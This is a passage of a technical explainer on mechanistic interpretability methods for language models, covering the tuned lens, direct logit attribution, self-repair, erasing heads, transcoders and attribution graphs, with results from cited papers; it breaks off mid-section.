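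Even plausible readings can be biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities for each token over a large sample of text and compared these averages with the final layer's. An unbiased lens would give the same averages, even if it were often wrong about individual tokens. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how much probability distributions differ. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes, differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. A rise in a token's probability from one layer to the next may therefore reflect a decrease in the lens's bias rather than anything the layer did for this prompt.

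Part of the explanation is that applying the lens at layer $k$ amounts to ablating all later layers by setting their outputs to zero. If those outputs have a large average, the final normalization and unembedding receive a vector unlike any they received in training, which is a familiar problem with ablation. The residual stream can also represent the same information differently at different depths. In Pythia 12B, a few directions with very high variance appear at layer 4, and the remaining directions drift gradually from layer to layer.

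The tuned lens corrects for both problems by adding a learned linear map and a learned constant for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_k(r_k) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_k r_k + c_k).$$

Belrose and colleagues train $A_k$ and $c_k$ to make the result as close as possible to the model's own final distribution. They don't train on the correct next word, because the lens could then learn to make predictions that the model doesn't make. The constant $c_k$ is a better estimate of the missing layers' outputs than zero, and the matrix $A_k$ converts the stream into the form that the output layer takes as input. Training $A_k$ and $c_k$ for every layer takes under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

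"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" found that the tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better across the models tested, which had up to 20 billion parameters. The paper also tested whether the tuned lens relied on the same information as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, it found the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens's output, replaced the stream's value along each direction with its average, and ran the rest of the model. The directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89.

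The results for the tuned lens's practical uses are more mixed. On nine multiple-choice tasks, Belrose and colleagues tried to detect prompts with an added instruction to print a wrong answer. A standard outlier detector applied to the sequence of tuned-lens readings had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on five tasks. On one of them, BoolQ, the detector achieved an AUC of 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens. But a simpler method that measures how unusual the middle-layer activations are did at least as well on eight of the nine tasks.

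This improvement has a drawback for attribution. The maps $A_k$ and $c_k$, which are not part of the model, approximate what the later layers usually do with the stream. A tuned-lens reading therefore combines what the earlier layers have written with a prediction of what the later layers will do. Because $A_k$ is linear, a reading can still be split exactly among the components written so far if its normalization is frozen. However, the shares add up to the lens's logit, which only approximates the model's.

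People still often cite the original logit lens post, *interpreting GPT*. For example, LessWrong posts from 2026 on auditing models with hidden behaviours and on the transparency of DiffusionGemma link to it.

### Heads that act through other heads

A component can help produce an answer by writing it to the final stream or by providing information that a later component uses. Direct logit attribution measures only the first. The difference is clear in the indirect-object task, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used to study GPT-2 small. The task's prompts are like the one about Mary and John, where the right answer is the name that appears only once.

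Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56. This comparison covers only the two names, and the right name's average probability among all tokens was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same task.

To find the heads that affect the logits directly, Wang and colleagues used path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits only by routes that avoid other heads. (These routes can pass through later MLPs, so "direct" is slightly broader here than in direct logit attribution.) Replacing heads 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), 9.6 and 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference. Wang and colleagues call these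 heads "name movers" because they attend to a name and copy it to the output. When the researchers passed name tokens through these heads' OV maps and then the output layer, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to, so replacing them increased the logit difference. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads reduce the penalty for confident mistakes. An exact decomposition must include such negative terms, because the name movers' effects alone add up to more than the model's final preference.

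Earlier heads cause the name movers to attend to Mary and not to John. Some of these heads detect that John's name is repeated and write this to the stream at the name's second occurrence. Another group, the S-inhibition heads, attends to that position and changes the name movers' queries, which lowers their attention to John. All these heads therefore affect the logits through the name movers' outputs, and direct logit attribution credits their work to the name movers. A ranking by direct effects would put the S-inhibition heads low, although the model uses them to choose between the names. Wang and colleagues' full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and most of these classes work through other heads.

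Direct effects are more useful for finding which component wrote a particular answer. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studied GPT-2 small's mistakes in predicting the third letter of an acronym. The model often failed when this letter was A or S. Splitting the logit difference among the heads showed that head 10.10 contributed most to the errors, and splitting that head's effect by letter showed which letters it promoted instead. This identifies where the wrong letter enters the final stream, but an earlier component may have passed head 10.10 the wrong information.

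### Self-repair

Ablation includes the indirect effects that direct logit attribution omits, but when a component is removed, later components often make up for part of the loss. The backup heads in the indirect-object task do this, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one whole attention layer is ablated, another compensates. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off units at random during training and might otherwise have explained the compensation.

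Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this by comparing the two methods:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit is 0.5. If replacing the head's output brings its direct effect to zero but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" measured this in Pythia-1B by replacing the outputs of single heads with outputs from unrelated text, across a million tokens of ordinary training data, and repeated the test on other models. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied so much from token to token that no simple rule held. For some heads, the direct effect did not predict the effect of ablation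 at all. Removing a helpful head sometimes raised the correct token's logit.

Some of this repair involves no head or MLP. Removing a head's output usually shortens the final residual vector, so the normalization divides by a smaller scale $S'$ and everything that remains gets larger. If $D$ is the head's direct effect on a logit $\ell$, the other components keep their outputs, and we ignore constants, Rushing and Nanda's formula reduces to

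$$\text{self-repair} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)(\ell - D).$$

In the three-component example, removing the head shortens the stream from 5 to 3.16. The logit for "Mary" falls from 11 to 7.9, a drop of only 3.1, although the head's direct effect was 6. But the difference between the "Mary" and "John" logits falls by 4.2, more than the direct effect of 3, because the remaining components give "John" a higher logit than "Mary" and the smaller scale amplifies that gap too. The normalization can therefore shrink or enlarge the effect of removing a head, depending on which quantity the researcher measures.

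Rushing and Nanda examined one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Setting the head to zero reduced the normalization scale on all of these tokens, and replacing its output with its output on other text reduced the scale on 90.66% of them. Across many layers and models, the normalization made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They describe this number as a rough indication, partly because they had to cap extreme values. They also sometimes describe it as a share of the self-repair instead. Freezing the normalization during an ablation removes this compensation.

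Another mechanism is what they call anti-erasure. Suppose an early component P adds $x$ to a logit, and a later component N subtracts $0.7x$ in response to P. Removing P also reduces N's effect to zero, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, and the scores that matched on the frozen linear step differ again.

| Score | P | N | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | $x$ | $-0.7x$ | $0.3x$ |
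| Drop when only this component is removed | $0.3x$ | $-0.7x$ | $-0.4x$ |
| Shapley value | $0.65x$ | $-0.35x$ | $0.3x$ |

The direct effects describe what each component wrote, while the ablation results describe what would happen without it, so both can be right even when they differ. Rushing and Nanda write that a component's "true effect" becomes unclear when other components fully compensate for its loss.

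They found that a small number of MLP neurons often did much of the anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron in the last MLP layer that contributed most to the repair made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten contributors on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

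Self-repair may happen because several heads respond to the same signal and the first one to act removes the need for the others, in which case the model needn't contain dedicated backups. On more varied text, Rushing and Nanda saw the "backup" heads of the indirect-object task copying names without any ablation. These heads also began copying names in the original task when the researchers gave them the stream that the name movers normally read. Belrose and colleagues found that deleting any single layer of Pythia 6.9B except the first hardly affected predictions, which fits this picture of gradual refinement. But Rushing and Nanda also note that some basic types of head don't appear to have substitutes, which is evidence against it as a general account.

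Partial repair is less harmful if the aim is only to find the important components. A few components usually have much larger effects than the rest, and they will often stay at the top of the list even if ablation understates their effects. Ablation is more likely to miss components near the cutoff, or those whose removal is completely repaired.

### Heads that erase earlier heads

Erasure can mislead direct logit attribution even when no component is ablated. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons perform "memory management" by reading what an earlier component wrote and writing its negative. They expected something like this because space in the residual stream is scarce. All the layers share the stream, and a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

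Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of later heads removing most of an earlier head's output in GELU-4L, a model with four layers, numbered 0 to 3. They measured how much of a component's output $b$ remained in the residual stream $a$ with the ratio $a \cdot b / \lVert b \rVert^2$, which is 1 if all of it remains and 0 if none does. For head 2 in layer 0, the ratio stayed near 1 until the attention heads of layer 2, when it fell almost to 0. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed 90.7% of the layer 0 head's output.

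To check whether these heads were responding to the early head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the vectors that the six heads copy, leaving the rest of the stream unchanged. The ratio after layer 2 was 0.91, compared with 0.12 in the normal run, so most of the erasure depended on the early head's output.

They then compared the heads' direct effects on the logit difference between the model's two most likely tokens. The early head's effect had a correlation of −0.70 with the part of the six heads' effect that came from erasing the early head's output. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution.

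The terms still add up exactly, because the sum includes the negative effects of the erasing heads. But a single term doesn't show that its component helped the model choose an answer. Janiak and colleagues built four prompts to demonstrate this. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model favours "bottom" over "top" by 1.07, and direct logit attribution gives the early head a substantial share of this preference. But when they gave the head input from 300 samples of unrelated text instead, its direct effect stayed about the same, so the head was not using the cupboard sentence. The same test sharply changed the effects of the four heads with the largest direct effects on each prompt.

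The zero baseline is part of the problem here, along with erasure. The head's output favours "bottom" on almost any text, and a zero baseline counts this constant contribution as a response to the prompt. If we used the head's average output $\bar h$ as the baseline, its share would be $w \cdot (h - \bar h)/S$, which would be close to zero. A mean baseline would thus avoid the mistake on these four prompts, though it wouldn't show that later heads erased the output.

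Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and using activation patching alongside direct logit attribution. Their evidence comes from one head in one small model, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. Cancellation probably isn't limited to GELU-4L, given the negative name movers and the erasing neurons in larger models. But those components may respond only to particular tokens, whereas the six heads removed most of the early head's output on ordinary text.

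To credit the components that act indirectly, we have to repeat the split further back, starting from the input to a name mover head instead of from the logits. This works for an attention head if we freeze its attention pattern and the scale of its normalization. We can't do the same for an MLP, because its nonlinear function doesn't split into one term per input.

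## Transcoders, which make paths through MLP layers linear

Because an MLP is nonlinear, its response to one direction in its input depends on all the others. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a + 2b - 3)$, where $a$ and $b$ measure how far the residual stream points in two directions. If $b = 0$, raising $a$ from 0 to 1 leaves the neuron's activation at 0. If $b = 1$, the same step raises the activation from 0 to 1, so $a$ has no fixed effect. Attributing an output to a neuron also often explains little, because many neurons each respond to several unrelated concepts.

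*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) addresses both problems by replacing the MLP with a transcoder, a wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, a network can store two non-negative features in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. If only one is active, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ recovers $f_1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ recovers $f_2$. If both are active, they partly cancel, which is called interference. Rarely active features are seldom active together, so the network loses little by storing them in the same dimension.

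Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that features may have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. Each neuron then responds to several features, although the features don't overlap.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, deliberately produced polysemantic neurons by training a dense MLP to imitate a sparse one. They first trained a small language model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. Another language model described each neuron in words and used the description to predict when the neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well (chance is 50%). Each neuron in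 the dense MLP mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders on either side of an MLP

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that tries to undo this mixing. It rebuilds an activation vector $x$ from a small number of active features:

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{SAE}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

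Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$), which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x)\rVert_1 ,$$

where the second term penalizes the sum of the activations and so keeps most of them at zero. In an invented example from Dunefsky and colleagues, an SAE splits the activations at the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me" into features for personal pronouns, indirect objects and playing sports.

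SAEs can describe what goes into an MLP and what comes out, but they don't describe what happens in between. Let $z$ be the activation of a feature before the MLP, $z'$ the activation of a feature after it, and $y$ the MLP's output. Gradient times activation gives the first feature the score

$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z} .$$

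The last factor changes with the input, because different inputs switch different neurons on. In the example above, $a$ gets a score of 0 when $(a, b) = (1, 0)$ and 2 when $(a, b) = (1, 1)$. Patching also measures the connection on one input at a time. Averaging over many inputs gives an overall score, but that score doesn't show how much the connection mattered on a particular input.

Suppose patching shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature on one prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues ask whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, and whether a Polish surname could ever fail to. We can't answer either question from a score for one prompt. Tracing the connection through the neurons is rarely practical, since an SAE feature usually combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

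### Imitating the computation

A transcoder has the same equations as an SAE but a different training target. Its input $x$ is the input to the MLP, and it has to predict the MLP's output:

$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}) + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x)\rVert_1 .$$

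An SAE trained on an MLP's output splits that output into features, while a transcoder approximates how the MLP computes its output from its input. A larger sparsity weight $\lambda$ makes fewer of the transcoder's features active but the approximation less accurate.

Dunefsky and colleagues gave each transcoder 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, or 24,576 per layer in GPT-2 small. Other researchers had already proposed transcoders under the names "predicting future activations" and "MLP stretchers", but hadn't explored them in detail.

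### An activation times a dot product

Take a feature in a later transcoder, with encoder vector $e'$ and bias $b'$. If it is active, the ReLU has no effect and its activation is $e' \cdot x' + b'$, where $x'$ is the residual stream at that layer. Since the stream is a sum, an earlier MLP with input $x$ contributes $e' \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x)$. Replacing this MLP with its transcoder gives

$$e' \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx e' \cdot \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i = \sum_i z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e'),$$

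where $d_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ and we ignore the transcoder's constant output $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$. The contribution of one earlier feature to the later one is therefore

$$\underbrace{z_i(x)}_{\text{depends on the input}} \; \underbrace{(d_i \cdot e')}_{\text{depends only on the weights}} .$$

This is direct logit attribution with the later feature's encoder vector in place of a token's unembedding vector.

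Suppose the later feature has encoder vector (1, 2) and bias −1. Earlier features A and B have decoder vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their dot products with the encoder vector are 3 and −1. Their contributions on two prompts are as follows.

| | Dot product | Activation, prompt 1 | Contribution | Activation, prompt 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Feature B | −1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | −4 |
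| Bias | | | −1 | | −1 |
| Sum before the ReLU | | | 4 | | −2 |
| Later feature's activation | | | 4 | | 0 |

If A is the feature for Polish surnames, we can use the dot products to answer both of the earlier questions. Any other feature with a large positive dot product, perhaps one for English surnames, can also activate the later feature. A can be active without activating the later feature if features with negative dot products outweigh it, as B does on the second prompt. But a large dot product doesn't show that the two features are ever active on the same text, so some connections found from the weights alone may never matter in practice.

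The contributions add up exactly to the sum before the ReLU, but they predict the effect of removing a feature only while the later feature stays on. On the first prompt, removing B raises the later feature from 4 to 5, as its contribution of −1 predicts. Removing A lowers the later feature from 4 to 0, a drop of 4 instead of the predicted 6.

Each transcoder feature still contains a ReLU, but the connections between features are linear. This alone doesn't favour transcoders over neurons, because in GPT-2 the dot product between one neuron's output weights and a later neuron's input weights is also fixed. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, acknowledge that transcoders and MLPs have similar architectures, and say that the difference is the transcoder's sparsity, which makes its units interpretable. The argument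 for transcoders thus depends on whether their features are easier to interpret than neurons. In many newer models, transcoders also differ from MLPs in structure, because each MLP neuron multiplies two values computed from separate weighted sums of the input, whereas a transcoder feature depends on only one weighted sum.

### Through attention heads and back to the tokens

A feature at one token position can also affect a later feature at another position through an attention head. If the head's attention weight from position $t$ to position $s$ is $A_{ts}$, the contribution is

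$$A_{ts}\; z_i^{(s)}\; \big(e' \cdot W_O W_V\, d_i\big).$$

The attention weight and the activation depend on the input, while the bracketed term depends only on the weights of the model and the transcoders. Dunefsky and colleagues treat the attention weight as fixed, so their method shows what information a head moved but not why it attended to that position. They also freeze the scale of each normalization, although it too depends on the input.

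The algorithm for finding a whole circuit on a prompt starts from one feature and computes the contributions of all earlier features, heads and token embeddings. It keeps the largest contributions, traces each of them back in the same way, and merges the resulting paths into a graph without counting shared sections twice. This procedure computes the input multiplied by the gradient, which earlier methods used as an approximate score. Here the score is exact because everything between two active features is linear.

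The weights also show which tokens can activate a feature directly. Multiplying the feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary gives a list of scores called a de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues conclude that the feature generally responds to Polish surnames, though "chenko" is a typical Ukrainian ending and "oglu" a Turkish one. Computing a de-embedding doesn't require running the model on any text, but it covers only the direct effect of a token's embedding, so it is less informative about features in later layers.

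Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much they could learn this way by trying to identify features without reading any of the text that activated them. One was in layer 8 of GPT-2 small (counting from 0). On a prompt they knew only by its number, the strongest contributions came from features for semicolons at the current position. Features for a year, an opening bracket and a surname at earlier positions also contributed through attention heads. They identified the surname feature from its fixed connections, which linked it to one early feature for Eastern European surnames and another for English ones. They guessed that the layer 8 feature responded to semicolons between academic citations in brackets, and confirmed this by reading the texts that activated it most strongly.

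### Tests against sparse autoencoders

A transcoder only approximates the MLP it replaces, so Dunefsky and colleagues checked whether transcoders were less interpretable or less accurate than SAEs. To compare interpretability, they drew 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on layer 15 of Pythia-410M and similar in sparsity and accuracy. A person judged each feature from the texts that activated it most, without knowing whether it came from the transcoder or the SAE.

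| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

A difference of three features in 50 could easily be due to chance. But 16 of the SAE's interpretable features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the transcoder's.

To compare accuracy, they replaced an MLP's output with the transcoder's or the SAE's and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. They tested GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B on 3.2 million tokens of text. Transcoders did at least as well as SAEs with the same number of active features, and their lead seemed to grow with model size. However, the researchers had limited computing power, so they used one learning rate for both, which they had chosen by testing transcoders. They accept that better settings might have put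 the SAEs ahead.

### Which years come after 1737?

Hanna and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. They found that the MLP in layer 10 was important and analysed its neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues later repeated the analysis with transcoders, using all 100 prompts with start years from 1700 to 1799.

The path they found starts with first-layer features that respond to two-digit numbers. Head 1 in layer 9 moves this information to the last position, where it activates features in layer 10. Each of the main layer 10 features responds to a range of starting years and raises the logits of the years that follow. The strongest connections according to the weights alone also came from features for two-digit numbers, although only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers.

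They then kept only the $k$ layer 10 features whose activations varied most across the prompts, set the others to zero, and did the same with neurons. With fewer than 24 units, the features preserved more of the model's preference for later years than the neurons did. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, apparently because it raised the logits of all years about equally. The features did better again without it, but Dunefsky and colleagues chose to leave it out after seeing the result. Even the complete transcoder didn't match the original MLP, so it gave a shorter but somewhat less accurate description of the computation.

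### The parallel work of Ge and colleagues

Ge and colleagues developed transcoders at about the same time, also for GPT-2 small. They combined the transcoders with SAEs on the embeddings and attention outputs to split everything written to the residual stream into features plus an error. They describe the result as a computation graph that is linear when the attention weights are fixed.

Their bracket example shows how contributions can exceed 100%. An SAE feature in an early attention layer is active inside square brackets. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an opening-bracket feature contributed 104.1% of its activation at a "1", 102.6% at the "2" and 314.2% at the "3". By the "3", one bracket has closed, and a closing-bracket feature subtracts from the total. Most of these contributions went through a single attention head.

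Ge and colleagues also look at why a head attends to a position, which Dunefsky and colleagues leave out. Before the softmax, the attention score between two positions is the product of a query from one and a key from the other, and both are linear in the residual stream. If we split the residual stream at each position into features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, where each term is the product of two activations and a fixed number. In a text that repeats "WebM", one head predicts the second "M" by copying the first. In the pairs that contributed most to its attention, one feature was for "Web" at the current position, and the other, at the first "M", was for tokens that follow "Web".

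To reduce a graph to its important features, they use Hierarchical Attribution, which runs one backward pass from the output and stops the gradient at any feature whose contribution falls below a threshold. Earlier features then get no credit for effects that pass through a discarded feature. On 20 prompts from the indirect-object task, this preserved more of the logit than discarding features after the backward pass. They also prove that the contributions of the graph's starting nodes add up to the output node's value, so they can measure how much a reduced graph explains without ablating anything. This avoids self-repair, but the measurement describes the linear graph and doesn't test what the original model would do without the discarded features.

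### Conflicting results on larger models

Transcoders didn't keep their advantage over SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that, at the same sparsity, transcoders harmed the model's predictions more than SAEs on the MLP's output did. The possible reasons it lists include Gemma's different kind of MLP, training improvements that helped SAEs more, and a mistake in one of the implementations.

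*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) also found that plain transcoders harmed predictions more than SAEs, although their features scored as more interpretable. It proposes the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map from input to output:

$$\mathrm{TC}_{\mathrm{skip}}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x .$$

The features no longer have to reproduce the linear part of the MLP, and skip transcoders did better than SAEs on both measures. Connections between features stay linear, because a contribution can pass through $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ just as it passes through a head's OV map. But $W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ is a dense matrix, so this part of the computation has no features to interpret.

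These comparisons can't show whether either method finds the units that the model uses, because nobody knows what those are. Korznikov and colleagues' sparse model offers a way around this, since only a few of its neurons are active at a time and they are mostly interpretable. They trained a transcoder and an SAE on one of its layers, each with 8,192 features and 8 active at once, like the layer itself. The SAE's normalized error was 0.038 and the transcoder's was 0.01. For each neuron's output vector, they then found the most similar decoder vector. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction, was 0.465 for the SAE and 0.709 for the transcoder. The test favours the transcoder, which has the same form as the layer and could in principle have copied it perfectly, yet even its average was well below 1.

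Transcoders have also been used in other kinds of model, such as the image generator FLUX.1, where *DifFRACT* (2026) found them comparable to SAEs or modestly better in all six comparisons. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. For the two smallest models, they also trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still uses single-layer transcoders to find circuits in Qwen-3 models.

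### Features that copy neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many transcoder features resemble individual neurons, though they should look different if neurons are the wrong units. The paper examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and counted a feature as a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder vectors both closely matched those of one MLP neuron. These features were usually a minority of the dictionary, but in late layers they accounted for around half of all feature activations, and for 82.8% in the largest Gemma 3 model.

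The other features were less reliable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, with each pair differing only in its random starting weights. When each transcoder had about 32,000 features, the two shared about 9,800, of which 7,600 were neuron features. With a million features each, they shared only 22,000. A circuit built from the unshared features could look different after the transcoder is retrained, even if the model hasn't changed.

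Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input. For each, they computed the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The cosine similarity between the two matrices was about 0.3 in that layer. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while the other features alone reached only about 0.05. So a transcoder can predict an MLP's output fairly well and still respond differently when the input changes. The product of activation and dot product gives an exact attribution for the transcoder, but it describes the original model only to the extent that the two compute the output in the same way. They didn't test larger interventions.

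Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced the full MLP with only its most active neurons at each token, and trained a linear map to correct those neurons' combined output. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than a transcoder did, although it reproduced the MLP's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on predictions.

Transcoder features did better than neurons on very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, and looked at the text that activated each most strongly. That text contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents these phrases as separate units or the transcoder created them.

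## Attribution graphs and their exact linear edges

An attribution graph is a diagram of the linear connections between transcoder features on one prompt, from the prompt's tokens to the model's next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, explains the method with an invented acronym. An 18-layer language model completed the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this answer contains features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", features that promote particular letters, and edges that measure how much each node adds to the next. The edges are exact for a modified copy of the model, but researchers use an approximate score to choose which edges to look at.

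Ameisen and colleagues use the same core method as Dunefsky and colleagues, who had also suggested adding nodes for the transcoders' errors. Ameisen and colleagues include these error nodes, use features that span several layers, and decide what to keep by looking at the whole graph at once.

### Features that write to many layers

In many transformers, the residual vector gets longer from layer to layer, so normalization shrinks what earlier layers wrote. The model has to keep amplifying information that later layers use. With a separate transcoder for each layer, this amplification appears as a chain of nearly identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length 7 that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features.

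A cross-layer transcoder can replace such a chain with one feature. Each feature reads the residual stream at a single layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer and of every later layer. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big),$$

and the reconstruction of the MLP's output $y^{\ell}$ is

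$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and turns it into zero otherwise. The matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ contains the decoder vectors with which the features of layer $\ell'$ write to layer $\ell$, so each feature has a different decoder vector for each layer it writes to. Training minimizes

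$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat y^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big),$$

where $W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ into one. Unlike a penalty on the sum of the activations, the tanh penalty levels off, so a very active feature adds little more to it than a moderately active one.

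Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on the 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

The extra decoder vectors increase the compute needed for training. In a model with $L$ layers, a cross-layer transcoder has about $L/2$ times as many decoder parameters as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and training one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. They still found that cross-layer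 transcoders did as well as per-layer ones or better for the same training compute, because the cross-layer ones need fewer features.

### The local replacement model

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's reconstruction gives a replacement model that can run on any text. It imitates the original only moderately well. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on text where the research model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, and the best replacement model's top token matched the research model's in 50% of cases. A small error in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, so errors build up.

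To study one prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model, which works only for that prompt:

1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, its normalization scales and the output $y^{\ell}$ of every MLP at every token position.
2. They replace each MLP with the transcoder's reconstruction plus an error term, $\varepsilon^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat y^{\ell}$, which they treat as a constant.
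3. They hold the attention patterns and normalization scales at their recorded values.

The resulting model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original model on this prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the transcoder is good. The match would hold even if every transcoder feature were switched off, because the error terms would then supply the whole output of every MLP.

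As with single-layer transcoders, the only nonlinear step left is inside each feature, where the JumpReLU turns the feature's pre-activation into its activation.

### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four types of node:

- An embedding node stands for the embedding of one token in the prompt.
- A feature node stands for one active feature at one token position.
- An error node carries the error term of one MLP at one token position.
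- An output node stands for the logit of one candidate for the next token.

Embedding nodes have no incoming edges because the computation starts with them. Error nodes have none either, because nobody knows how to split the error into features, so any path traced back to an error node stops there.

The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activation times a weight:

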